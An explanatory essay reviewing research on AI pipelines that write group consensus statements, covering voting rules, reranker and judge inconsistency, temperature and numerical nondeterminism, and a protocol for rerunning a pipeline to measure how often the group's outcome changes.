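Chooi and colleagues simulated elections on six US political topics. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, play adults whose profiles list age, job, religion, politics and more. For each topic, the model wrote one statement as each of 100 adults, then ranked all 100 statements from each adult's point of view. They repeated this ten times per topic. From every set of rankings, they drew four random samples of 20 voters and 20 statements, and used each voting rule to pick a winner from the sample alone. They calculated the winner's critical epsilon, which measures how far it is from being safe against a veto, using all 100 voters and statements.

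One of the rules, veto-by-consumption, is designed for this test. It treats each statement as a portion of food. All voters eat at the same speed, starting with the statement they like least and moving on to the one they like next least when a portion is gone. The statement whose portion lasts longest wins.

| Mean critical epsilon | Veto-by-consumption | Borda count | Schulze | Instant-runoff | Plurality | Random pick |
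|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

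A smaller critical epsilon is better. Chooi and colleagues write at one point that a good method picks statements with a relatively large critical epsilon, but this must be a slip, since their definition and conclusions require the opposite.

The five voting rules come out in the same order on every topic and on several sets of real ballots, including those from Habermas Machine participants. If Borda and Schulze were equally good, the same one would beat the other on all six topics only about 3 percent of the time. Plurality is worse than a random pick throughout. With 20 ballots spread over 20 statements, a statement can win with a few first-place votes even if most other voters rank it near the bottom.

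The averages for abortion depend heavily on a few bad elections. With 100 voters and 100 statements, critical epsilon moves in steps of 0.01, so the 40 results can be partly reconstructed from the published percentiles. In 30 of the 40 elections, the Schulze method picked a statement that no coalition could block, and Borda did so in 35. The worst result under both rules was 0.19, which accounts for nearly half of Schulze's average of 0.0108 and almost two thirds of Borda's average. A critical epsilon of 0.19 can mean, for example, that 40 of the voters all rank the chosen statement below the same 79 alternatives.

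The test was also easy, since 58 percent of randomly chosen statements on abortion and 71 to 74 percent on the other topics were already safe from any veto. This is probably because every profile was prompted to write a "bridging statement" that looks for common ground, so the pool contained few extreme positions. When most statements have a critical epsilon of 0, that measure can't distinguish between them, so Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score.

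Borda did well in the simulation, but this doesn't settle the choice between it and the Schulze method, because near-copies among the drafts can change the result of a Borda count. Each simulated statement came from a different profile, so the pool probably held fewer near-copies than a batch of sixteen drafts from one prompt would. The four samples from each set of rankings differed in both voters and statements, so the spread between elections doesn't isolate the effect of the candidates.

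### When a model writes or picks the statement

Chooi and colleagues also replaced the vote with a model that wrote a new statement. One version was given only the topic, and the other three were also given the 20 sampled statements, those statements with the voters' rankings, or descriptions of the voters. Chooi and colleagues describe the results as better than those of many standard voting rules, including Schulze. That is true of all four versions on abortion, but Schulze beat all four on four of the other five topics.

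The results got much worse when all the voters were conservative:

| Mean critical epsilon | Abortion, mixed voters | Abortion, conservative voters | Environment, mixed voters | Environment, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0085 | 0.0843 |
| Model, with statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0168 | 0.0230 |
| Model, with statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0080 | 0.0280 |
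| Model, with voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 | 0.0065 |
| Random statement from outside the pool | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.0073 | 0.0153 |
| Veto-by-consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |

The table leaves out a second random baseline because its six values are the same for conservative and progressive voters, which looks like a copying error.

Three of the four versions did worse than a random statement when the topic was abortion and the voters were conservative. Chooi and colleagues expected this kind of problem because developers train chatbots to suit the general population. The prompt may also have contributed by asking for a middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives. That is a poor instruction for a group that mostly agrees, and it may have led the model to accommodate views from outside the group.

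The decline didn't occur in every case. On healthcare, the version given only the topic did slightly better with conservatives than with mixed voters, and with voter descriptions, critical epsilon stayed below 0.01 on every topic except abortion. On abortion, the topic-only version's critical epsilon rose far less with progressive voters, to 0.0185. A pipeline tested on a representative sample may not work as well in a consultation with a local group that leans strongly one way.

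In another test, the model picked one of the existing statements instead of writing its own. Giving it the voters' full rankings along with the 20 statements made its picks worse on the three most divisive topics and somewhat better on the other three. On abortion, the mean, where higher is worse, rose from 0.0038 to 0.0143. When the model could choose from all 100 statements, adding rankings raised the mean from 0.0013 to 0.0593, about as bad as a random pick. A chatbot evidently doesn't count the rankings in its prompt as a voting rule would, so it makes more sense to count them in ordinary code.

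### Searching for a statement that suits the least satisfied person

Blair and Larson tested methods that build in fairness while the statement is being written. They used three questions from the Habermas Machine data: whether we live in a golden age of democracy, whether the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger or weaker, and whether it is okay to use animals for food. Four or five people had written opinions on each question. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the statements and also simulated each participant, prompted with that person's opinion.

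Their score, egalitarian perplexity, measures how unexpected a statement is to the stand-in that finds it most surprising. For a statement *X* with *L* tokens,

$$\text{EPPL}(X) = \max_i \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where π*ᵢ* is the probability that person *i*'s stand-in gives to the next token. A score of 4 means that the most surprised stand-in gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four. Lower is better.

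Beam search keeps the four best partial statements at each step, extends each by one token, and discards all but the best four again. Finite lookahead tries continuations up to four tokens long, commits to the first token of the best one, and repeats. Best of four writes four complete statements and keeps the one with the lowest score. The fourth method is the public Habermas Machine code, with four candidates and a round of simulated critiques. The table gives means and standard deviations across three seeds:

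| Method | Democracy | Ties to Europe | Animals for food | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 ± 0.37 | 2.66 ± 0.15 | 2.74 ± 0.25 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 ± 0.66 | 3.83 ± 0.20 | 4.43 ± 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Best of four | 8.57 ± 1.15 | 6.70 ± 0.32 | 3.77 ± 0.75 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 ± 4.76 | 10.39 ± 2.14 | 8.03 ± 1.94 | 9.67 |

Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about two thirds of the printed value to nearly eight times it. The overall figures in the appendix fit a formula that divides by three instead of two, which understates the spread in a small sample. Beam search still scored higher than best of four on the first two questions, where the 95 percent intervals don't overlap. On the third question the intervals do overlap, and lookahead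 scored worse than best of four.

The Habermas Machine code's scores had the largest spread relative to their mean on all three questions, between 21 and 45 percent. This pipeline may therefore be less repeatable than the others, but two runs can score differently while taking the same position, and even statements with opposite positions can get the same score.

A bigger problem is that beam search, lookahead and best of four all choose text using the same measure Blair and Larson use to evaluate them, or one very close to it. Only the Habermas Machine optimizes for something else. Its original statements scored worst, at 15.69, and Blair and Larson suggest this may be because a different model, the fine-tuned Chinchilla, wrote them. Llama can assign a low probability to text in another model's style even when the person Llama represents would agree with every word.

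The appendix repeats the comparison on five questions with Google's Gemma 2 9B as the writer. When Gemma also scored the statements, beam search got 7.84, slightly worse than the best of 50 candidates at 7.43 (lower is better). When Llama scored the same statements, beam search got 10.16, worse than even the best of five at 7.67. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which ranked the statements on behalf of each participant, also put the best of 50 first, but it placed beam search slightly ahead of the best of five. Beam search's large lead in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on the same model writing and judging the statements.

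The printed statements show how much the method can change the content. On democracy, beam search produced a flat denial that this is a golden age. Best of four produced a statement that most Western countries enjoy a relatively high level of democratic freedom, and the Habermas Machine code produced one describing the idea as complex and contentious. These are single examples, so another seed might have given different positions. On the other two questions, the original Habermas Machine's statements each repeat one participant's paragraph almost word for word.

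### The number of candidates

The same appendix contains a direct test of the number of candidates, again with Gemma as the writer and three seeds for each of five questions. The figures are mean egalitarian perplexities:

| Candidates | Best of *N*, Gemma scores | Best of *N*, Llama scores | Habermas code, Gemma scores | Habermas code, Llama scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59 | 11.92 | 15.54 | 12.20 |
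| 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 17.38 | 11.73 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 7.32 | 19.61 | 13.37 |
| 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 15.55 | 12.82 |

Going from one candidate to 20 cut the score for best of *N* by 63 percent when Gemma did the scoring and by 39 percent when Llama did. Most of the improvement under Llama's scoring came with the first five candidates. This pattern would be expected if selection partly finds better statements and partly finds statements that the selector happens to rate well. The standard deviations range from about 2 to 11, so the slight worsening between 20 and 50 candidates is probably noise. Llama's entries for five and ten candidates have the same mean and standard deviation, which may be a copying error.

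Generating more candidates did not visibly improve the score of the Habermas Machine code. Its Schulze election selects the statement that majorities prefer, but the score depends only on the least satisfied person, so a larger batch could produce a winner that majorities like better without changing the score. The critique round also rewrites the winner, which may remove some of the effect of selection.

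In their 2026 description of the machine, Tessler and colleagues give 32 candidates as an example, twice the number in the original experiments. Blair and Larson's table gives little reason to expect a better average score from generating more than 20. But the larger pool might still give the group a statement that takes a different position, and average perplexity doesn't measure that.

More search can also give worse results. Beam search did best with four partial statements when Gemma scored the results and with six when Llama did. With eight, it did worse on every measure. Blair and Larson attribute this to pruning, which can discard a partial statement that would have ended better in favor of one that scores well early.

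### Model judges that contradict themselves

If a reranker's judgments vary between runs, the winner can change even when the candidates stay the same. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

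| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Comparing two conversations is closer to reranking because it asks for a preference. But the judge decides which answer is better in general, while a reranker has to predict which one a particular person would prefer. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3 percent of the comparisons, though newer models may do better.

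A rough calculation shows how this inconsistency could affect a group. Suppose the judge has a usual verdict on every pair and is equally likely to depart from it on each. Because its three verdicts matched in 61.3 percent of cases, it would depart from the usual verdict about 15 percent of the time. If a reranker predicted five people's votes with that much noise, the choice of a 3–2 majority would still win in about 70 percent of runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts for each person would raise that to 84 percent.

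In the summary task, majority votes also made the judges more accurate. Qwen3's accuracy against human labels rose from 79.4 percent for a single run to 80.6 percent, and the other two judges gained slightly more than two percentage points. Turning sampling off made each judge give the same answer every time, but its accuracy was slightly below the single-run average. A pipeline that turns sampling off therefore gets a reproducible ranking, but may repeat the same mistake on every run.

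Simulated voters can also make consistent errors. When Chooi and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to score all 100 statements at its low reasoning setting, its rankings had a correlation of −0.99 with the statements' order in the prompt. They avoided this by having the model repeatedly pick its ten most and ten least preferred statements from those that remained. A reranker given sixteen drafts in one prompt could have the same fault, so it should be tested, for instance by shuffling the drafts and scoring them again.

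In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) measured how much the results of a working medical ranking pipeline vary between reruns. Gemma 4 26B reranks 30 possible diagnoses of a rare disease at a temperature of 0.3. Chen reran the pipeline on 624 patients, each time removing one component that acts only after the ranking is final, so any change in the ranking had to come from sampling. The share of patients with the correct diagnosis in first place moved by up to 2.4 percentage points.

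Most of the instability doesn't show up in that figure. In one rerun the share fell by only 1.8 points, but the result changed for 57 patients, or 9 percent. The correct diagnosis lost first place for 34 of them and gained it for 23. The count leaves out patients whose top result changed from one wrong diagnosis to another. For a group statement, any change of winner matters, so a stable average score across many groups is weak evidence that each group would get the same statement again. Chen's ranking also gives 60 percent of the weight to a fixed score that involves no language model, which probably reduces the noise. But a diagnosis has a correct answer, while two drafts of a compromise may be nearly equal, so neither the 2.4 points nor the 9 percent can be used as an estimate for group statements.

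Chen also varied the number of diagnoses that the model reranked. With ten diagnoses, the correct one came first for 31.1 percent of the study's 1,122 patients, compared with 35.3 percent with 30 and 35.0 percent with 50. But among patients for whom the fixed score had already put the correct diagnosis first, the share for whom it stayed first fell from 87.8 to 85.1 percent as the list grew. Between 30 and 50 diagnoses, these losses cancelled the gains from a longer list.

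### Temperature and agreement between agents

*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on six open models. Two copies of a model labelled 579 segments of online maths tutoring using a fixed list of categories, such as "greeting" or "guiding feedback". If they disagreed, they discussed the segment, and if they still couldn't agree, a third copy decided.

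Higher temperatures made agreement in the first round less likely for all six models. The odds ratios for a rise of 1 in temperature ranged from 0.59 to 0.07. For example, if two agents agreed in the first round on 80 percent of segments at a temperature of 0, these ratios imply that they would agree on between 70 and 22 percent at a temperature of 1, depending on the model. Higher temperatures also made the odds that the agents never agreed two to four times higher in the five models with enough such cases to analyse.

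Part of this effect is built into the design. Some pairs had the same assigned personality and therefore nearly the same prompt, so they would be expected to give the same answer at a temperature of 0. Temperature changed how often the copies differed much more than it changed their accuracy against human labels, which fell slightly with temperature in two models and showed no clear change in the other four.

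In this study, "consensus" means that two copies of a model choose the same label from a list, and their choice can be checked against a human answer. This is very different from opinion aggregation, because there are no opinions to reconcile and no one writes a compromise. The results varied widely between models, as they did in the strategic games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*.

None of these studies varies the temperature at which a model writes consensus statements and then compares the resulting positions. A future study could adapt the design of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* to do this. That paper takes 301 policy questions from the Habermas Machine data, each answerable with "yes", "no" or "I am not sure", and writes 20 prompts per question, for a total of 6,020. Replacing the prompt variants with reruns at several temperatures would show how often the position changes.

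## How to measure the spread by rerunning the pipeline

No published study seems to have rerun a complete opinion-aggregation pipeline many times on the same opinions and counted how often the group statement took a different position. Blair and Larson came closest, with three seeds per question, but they compared perplexity scores rather than positions. Anyone who operates a pipeline can measure how often the position changes, and rerunning the steps before people vote or write critiques requires no new participants.

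Rerunning the pipeline is also cheap. Twenty reruns with 16 candidates each and five participants take 320 drafts and 1,600 predicted ratings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each draft uses about 600 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each rating uses 500 and 300, the twenty reruns cost around $40.

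### The protocol

1. Freeze the inputs. Save the question, the opinions exactly as people wrote them, and every prompt, including the reranker's. If the pipeline shuffles opinions or picks examples at random, leave that randomness in, because it is part of what a real group would get. Don't fix the seed.

2. Pin the models. Record the exact version of the writer and the reranker, and write down the settings left at their defaults. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so changing only the model name can change the effort too. Anthropic also offers an option that passes declined requests to an older Claude model. If it is on, the log should show which model wrote each draft.

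3. Choose the number of reruns, *R*, and the rule for sorting statements into outcomes before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to stop when the pipeline looks stable.

4. Run the whole pipeline *R* times, starting from the opinions each time. Turn off any cache that stores finished responses, since it would return the same text again and make the pipeline look perfectly stable. Spread the runs over different hours, because server load can affect the output.

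5. Save every candidate, the order of opinions behind it, every score and ranking, and any tie with the way the software broke it. The winners alone won't show whether a tie or a rare draft decided a run.

6. Sort the winning statements into outcomes without knowing which run or setting produced them.

It is best to rerun the pipeline soon after the consultation, because companies retire hosted models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists September 1, 2027 as the earliest date that model could be retired. If someone challenges a group statement in 2028, nobody may be able to rerun the pipeline. An operator who uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can keep a copy.

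### When two texts count as the same outcome

Twenty reruns will usually produce twenty different texts, so the measured spread depends on which differences you count. Suppose 14 of the 20 statements support keeping the voting age at 18, another four support keeping it and also call for more civic education, and two support lowering it for local elections. Five of the 14 also promise a review after the next election. The reranker's mean predicted ratings for the three policies are 4.4, 4.8 and 4.6 out of 7, respectively.

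| Two statements are the same if they have | Split of 20 reruns | Most common outcome | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 20 different texts | 5% | 100% |
| The same commitments, including the review | 9, 5, 4, 2 | 45% | 72% |
| The same main policy | 14, 4, 2 | 70% | 48% |
| The same stance on lowering the age | 18, 2 | 90% | 19% |
| Mean ratings within half a point | 20 | 100% | 0% |

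All five rows describe the same texts. The last rule is the least useful because it treats opposite policies as one outcome whenever they are about equally popular. I would use the main policy as the primary measure and report the stance result next to it. The list of policies will vary with the topic, but someone should write it before the reruns start.

Stance is the easiest thing to code. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) phrase each topic as a claim, such as that Brazil should decriminalise abortion. A model judge then gives each answer one of four verdicts, which separate neutrality from refusal, and cites the passage that supports its verdict so a person can check it. The same approach suits group statements. A statement that only describes both sides should get its own category, because a group that receives it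 has not endorsed the status quo.

Coding policy commitments takes more work because the coder has to list everything a statement on the topic might commit the group to, then mark which items each statement contains. This records compromises that coding only for stance would miss, such as lowering the voting age for local elections only.

Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, let software group the statements without a codebook, but the groups may reflect length or tone instead of policy. "The voting age should be lowered" and "the voting age should not be lowered" share nearly all their words, and some embedding models place such pairs close together. Someone should read several statements from each group before trusting the count.

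Participants' ratings are the most direct test of whether a difference between statements matters to them. Two statements could count as the same if no participant rates them more than a point apart. But this rule can fail to sort statements into distinct groups, because A may be within a point of B, and B within a point of C, while A and C are two points apart. In that case it is simpler to report the share of pairs that differ than to group the statements.

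If a model does the coding, its errors will look like spread. Suppose the pipeline always returns the same policy, but the coder independently mistakes it for one particular other policy in 5 percent of texts. Two runs will appear to differ 9.5 percent of the time. Coding each text more than once, or having a person check a sample, shows how large this effect is.

A coder that compares statements in pairs should see each pair in both orders. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models chose the better of two replies to someone describing a personal conflict. When the replies swapped places, the models kept their preference in only 49.2 percent of cases on average, and individual models ranged from 23.5 to 74.6 percent. Those models are old, and the prompt didn't allow ties. Newer models should be better at deciding whether two statements contain the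 same policy, but swapping the order is an easy check.

### Measuring the spread

Let *n*ₖ be the number of reruns that return outcome *k*. The modal share is the largest *n*ₖ divided by *R*. In the example it is 14/20, or 70 percent.

With only 20 runs, that figure is imprecise. A Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula, gives a range for the true share:

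$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2R} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{R}+\frac{z^2}{4R^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{R}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If 14 of 20 runs give the most common outcome, the interval is about 48 to 85 percent, so that outcome may account for less than half of all runs. With 70 of 100, the interval is about 60 to 78 percent.

The modal share is also slightly too high on average when two outcomes are almost equally common, because the analyst identifies the most common outcome only after counting. If a pipeline returns two outcomes equally often, the modal share across sets of 20 runs will average 59 percent, although the true share is 50 percent.

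The chance that two runs disagree uses the whole split:

$$D = 1-\sum_k \frac{n_k(n_k-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

Twenty runs form 190 pairs, and 92 of those pairs have different outcomes, so *D* is 48 percent. Subtracting the sum of the squared shares from 1 gives 46 percent, which is a little low because it lets a run be paired with itself. The standard error of *D* is about 11 percentage points here. I find *D* the easiest measure to explain to participants, since it estimates the chance that a second run would have given them a different outcome.

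Entropy also uses the whole split:

$$H = -\sum_k \hat p_k \log_2 \hat p_k$$

Entropy is 0 if every run gives the same outcome and rises as the runs spread over more outcomes. In the example it is 1.16 bits, about the same as for 2.2 equally common outcomes. Entropy gives rare outcomes more weight than *D* does, but small samples often miss rare outcomes, so the estimate tends to be too low.

An outcome that never appeared in 20 runs may still be fairly common. If its probability is *p*, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. So 20 runs can't rule out an unseen outcome with a probability below about 14 percent. With 100 runs, that limit drops to about 3 percent.

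None of these measures shows who gains or loses when the outcome changes. For that, the analyst can take each participant's highest and lowest predicted support across the reruns:

| | Keep at 18 (14 runs) | Keep, with civic education (4 runs) | Lower for local elections (2 runs) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
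| Person 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Person 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | |

The group's mean barely moves between runs, while person 5's predicted support ranges from 2 to 6. Adding runs can widen a range but not narrow it, so the range should be reported with the number of runs. Counting how often each person's predicted support falls below the midpoint of 4 also helps. Person 5 falls below it in 18 of the 20 runs, and person 1 in two.

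Ideally, these ratings should come from a different scorer than the one that picked the winners. The original scorer's predictions for the winners will be too high on average because of the winner's curse.

A high modal share doesn't mean that a statement is good, as the example of the overrated compromise showed. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, sampled several answers to difficult factual questions and found that strong agreement among them was a sign of a shared error. However, a smaller model had consistently got these questions wrong, which makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely than usual.

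### Finding which step causes the spread

Two reruns can differ because of the order of the opinions, the sampled drafts, the scores or how a tie is broken. A nested design separates these causes by keeping the earlier steps fixed and redoing only the later ones. Similarly, the test questions, replies and judges in a study by Zhao and colleagues all came from models that can vary, and they kept the questions and replies fixed while changing only the judges.

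The analyst starts at the end of the pipeline and works backwards. Redrawing the ties on saved scores needs only ordinary code. Rescoring the saved candidates needs the reranker but no new drafts. Sampling new candidates with the opinions in the same order brings in the writing model, and reshuffling the opinions as well gives a full rerun. At each level, the measure is how often two runs that share everything earlier return different outcomes. Here is a made-up set of results:

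| Two runs share | They differ | Added by |
|---|---|---|
| Order, candidates and scores | 3% | Ties: 3 points |
| Order and candidates | 12% | Scoring: 9 points |
| Order of opinions | 40% | Sampling: 28 points |
| Only the opinions | 48% | Order: 8 points |

In this case, spending money on scoring each draft many times would make little sense, because more than half of the spread comes from sampling the drafts.

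The percentages can't fall from one row to the next, apart from sampling error. To see why, let *p*ₖ be the chance that a particular batch of candidates leads to outcome *k*. This chance varies from batch to batch, and

$$D_{\text{full rerun}} - D_{\text{same batch}} = \sum_k \operatorname{Var}(p_k)$$

The right-hand side is a sum of variances, so it is never negative. It is zero if every batch has the same chance of leading to each outcome, in which case all the variation comes from scoring and ties.

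The share of the spread attributed to each step depends partly on how the steps interact. For example, noise in the scores only matters when a batch contains two candidates with nearly equal scores, so a change in sampling can alter the share attributed to scoring. The design of the reruns also has to match the pipeline. The 2022 DeepMind system shuffled the opinions for every candidate, so keeping "the same order" means reusing the same set of 16 orders. If a pipeline never shuffles the opinions, their order adds no spread between runs, and reshuffling them measures the effect of changing a setting.

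Small contributions take many runs to detect. With 20 pairs of runs, a disagreement rate of 40 percent has a standard error of 11 points, which is larger than the 8 points due to order in the example. About 200 pairs would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points and cost roughly $800 under the earlier assumptions.

If the reranker scores each draft separately, software can draw thousands of artificial batches from the 320 saved drafts and pick a winner from each. This estimates what would happen with four candidates instead of 16, or with the minimum instead of the mean, without new model calls. But resampling doesn't add information about rare drafts. If 16 of the 320 drafts lower the voting age for local elections, and the reranker always ranks that policy first, the estimated chance that it wins a batch of 16 is 56 percent. Sampling error in the number of such drafts alone gives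 that estimate a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 74 percent.

### Changing one setting at a time

To measure the effect of a setting, the operator changes only that setting and repeats the reruns on the same opinions. For the aggregation rule and the tie-breaking rule, both versions can use the same saved candidates and scores, so any difference in the winner comes from the rule. Testing a new temperature requires new drafts, which makes chance a much bigger problem.

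Suppose the pipeline returns "keep" in 14 of 20 runs at one temperature and in 18 of 20 at another. The modal share rises from 70 to 90 percent, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.24. If the true shares are 70 and 90 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference requires about 60 runs at each temperature.

The runs at the two settings should alternate. If all the runs at one temperature happen on Monday and all the others on Friday, a change in the provider's software could look like an effect of temperature. Running the original setting as two separate blocks also helps, because if those identical blocks differ by as much as the two temperatures do, the experiment hasn't shown an effect. Chen measured noise in much the same way by rerunning the medical pipeline.

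Changing one setting at a time can miss how settings interact. In the calculations with rare drafts, lowering the temperature made the results more repeatable with one candidate but less repeatable with 64. A small grid, such as two temperatures by three batch sizes, would reveal this interaction. The grid should also cover several groups, because a setting that makes one group's statement more stable may make another's less stable, and an average over groups could hide both effects.

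### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Greedy decoding, at a temperature of zero, would remove the spread by showing only one point of the distribution, and possibly an unusual one. In the earlier voting-age example, 70 percent of drafts simply kept the age at 18, so the greedy draft would probably do so too. All 16 candidates would then be identical, and the group would always get a type of statement that wins only 0.3 percent of 16-candidate runs with ordinary sampling.

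The result can also depend on details that nobody chose but that stay the same in every run, such as the order of the replies. Zhao and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of zero, and the average judge still did not keep its preference about half the time when the replies swapped places. Rerunning the same prompt at zero would not have revealed this.

Greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable either, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders produces different results in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but the same result in the 32-bit format FP32.

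In one of two greedy runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a 49.75 percent probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the two texts diverged at that word. Two runs that write a group statement could diverge in the same way after "the voting age should".

Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware configurations, combining two types of GPU (the chips that run the models), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a contest maths test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32. The two models that don't reason at length before answering varied by less than two points. Group statements are short, which should limit the variation, but many current models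 write long chains of reasoning first, and an early difference can grow over that extra text. Small differences may also change a maths answer more easily than a position on the voting age, so these figures can't replace a test of the pipeline itself.

Users of a hosted model can't control most of this. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the differences that users see to varying server load. The load determines how many requests the server processes together in a batch. Changes in the batch are a common reason for the order of the additions to change, and that order matters because of the rounding that Yuan and colleagues describe. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user doesn't know which batch a request will join.

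Engineers can fix the problem, but the fixes reduce speed somewhat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproducibility of large models as a tractable engineering problem and presents two methods. One makes the result independent of batch size. The other, LLM-42, checks the generated tokens and rolls back where necessary, and its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs exact repeatability.

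Rounding also affects sampling above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the effect as a shift in the model's token probabilities, which explains why two runs with the same seed can produce different text. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.48, and the software picks "know" if that number is below the word's probability. With the two sets of probabilities above, it picks "know" in the run where the probability is 0.4975 and another word in the run where it is 0.4664.

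Exact repeatability helps with audits, but like a fixed seed, it doesn't show what other statements the group might have received. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes making deterministic inference a goal, arguing that the variability itself matters. For measurement, Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

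They also warn that the spread across runs mixes the model's own uncertainty with numerical noise. A researcher comparing two models needs to separate these sources, but both matter to a group that wants to know whether it would get the same statement again.

### Which settings users can still change

Several current hosted models no longer let users choose a temperature at all:

| Model | Custom temperature |
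|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Users should leave it out, and some values cause an error |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Must be 1.0 or unset |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Can be set |

The GPT rows follow OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove the temperature and nucleus cut-off settings from any request that uses reasoning. The Claude rows follow Anthropic's guide and the AWS page, and the Gemini row follows Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page.

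Gemini's behaviour is the most likely to mislead because the request succeeds even though the temperature is ignored, with no error to alert the operator. Someone who tested five temperatures on this model would get five samples from the same distribution and might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. Schmalbach's blog post about the change makes the same point about existing software, which can keep running after losing a control its developers expected. A quick check is to request the same draft ten times at the lowest temperature. If the ten texts vary as much as they do at the default, the setting probably has no effect.

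OpenAI's restriction also covers token probabilities, so a reranker built on GPT-6 Astra can't use them to calculate a weighted average rating the way Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4o. It would have to use the single rating the model writes, or average the ratings from several answers.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same response. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page promises only a "best effort" to repeat it and warns that small variations are possible even at a temperature of zero. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention seeds.

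Anyone can still measure the spread at a provider's default settings, which are the ones a group would actually get. Experiments on temperature need a model with reasoning turned off or an open-weight model. Jourlin ran open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card, with a temperature of 0.3, a nucleus cut-off of 0.9 and a fixed seed. For hosted reasoning models, the effort level is now a more practical setting to vary than temperature.

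### Stages that involve people

Reruns can repeat only the software's steps, not the participants' decisions. In the Habermas Machine, participants rank four winning statements and then write critiques of the one they chose. Reruns can't show how they would have ranked a different four, but the outcome distribution shows which statements they would probably have been offered. For example, an outcome that wins 10 percent of runs has a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once among four independent winners.

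The critiques are harder to reuse because people wrote them about one statement. If the group criticised a statement that supported keeping the voting age at 18, its comments may make no sense when applied to one that supports lowering it. The operator can hold the chosen statement and the real critiques constant and rerun only the revision. This measures how much the revised statement varies when the first-round results are fixed, but excludes any variation carried over from the first round.

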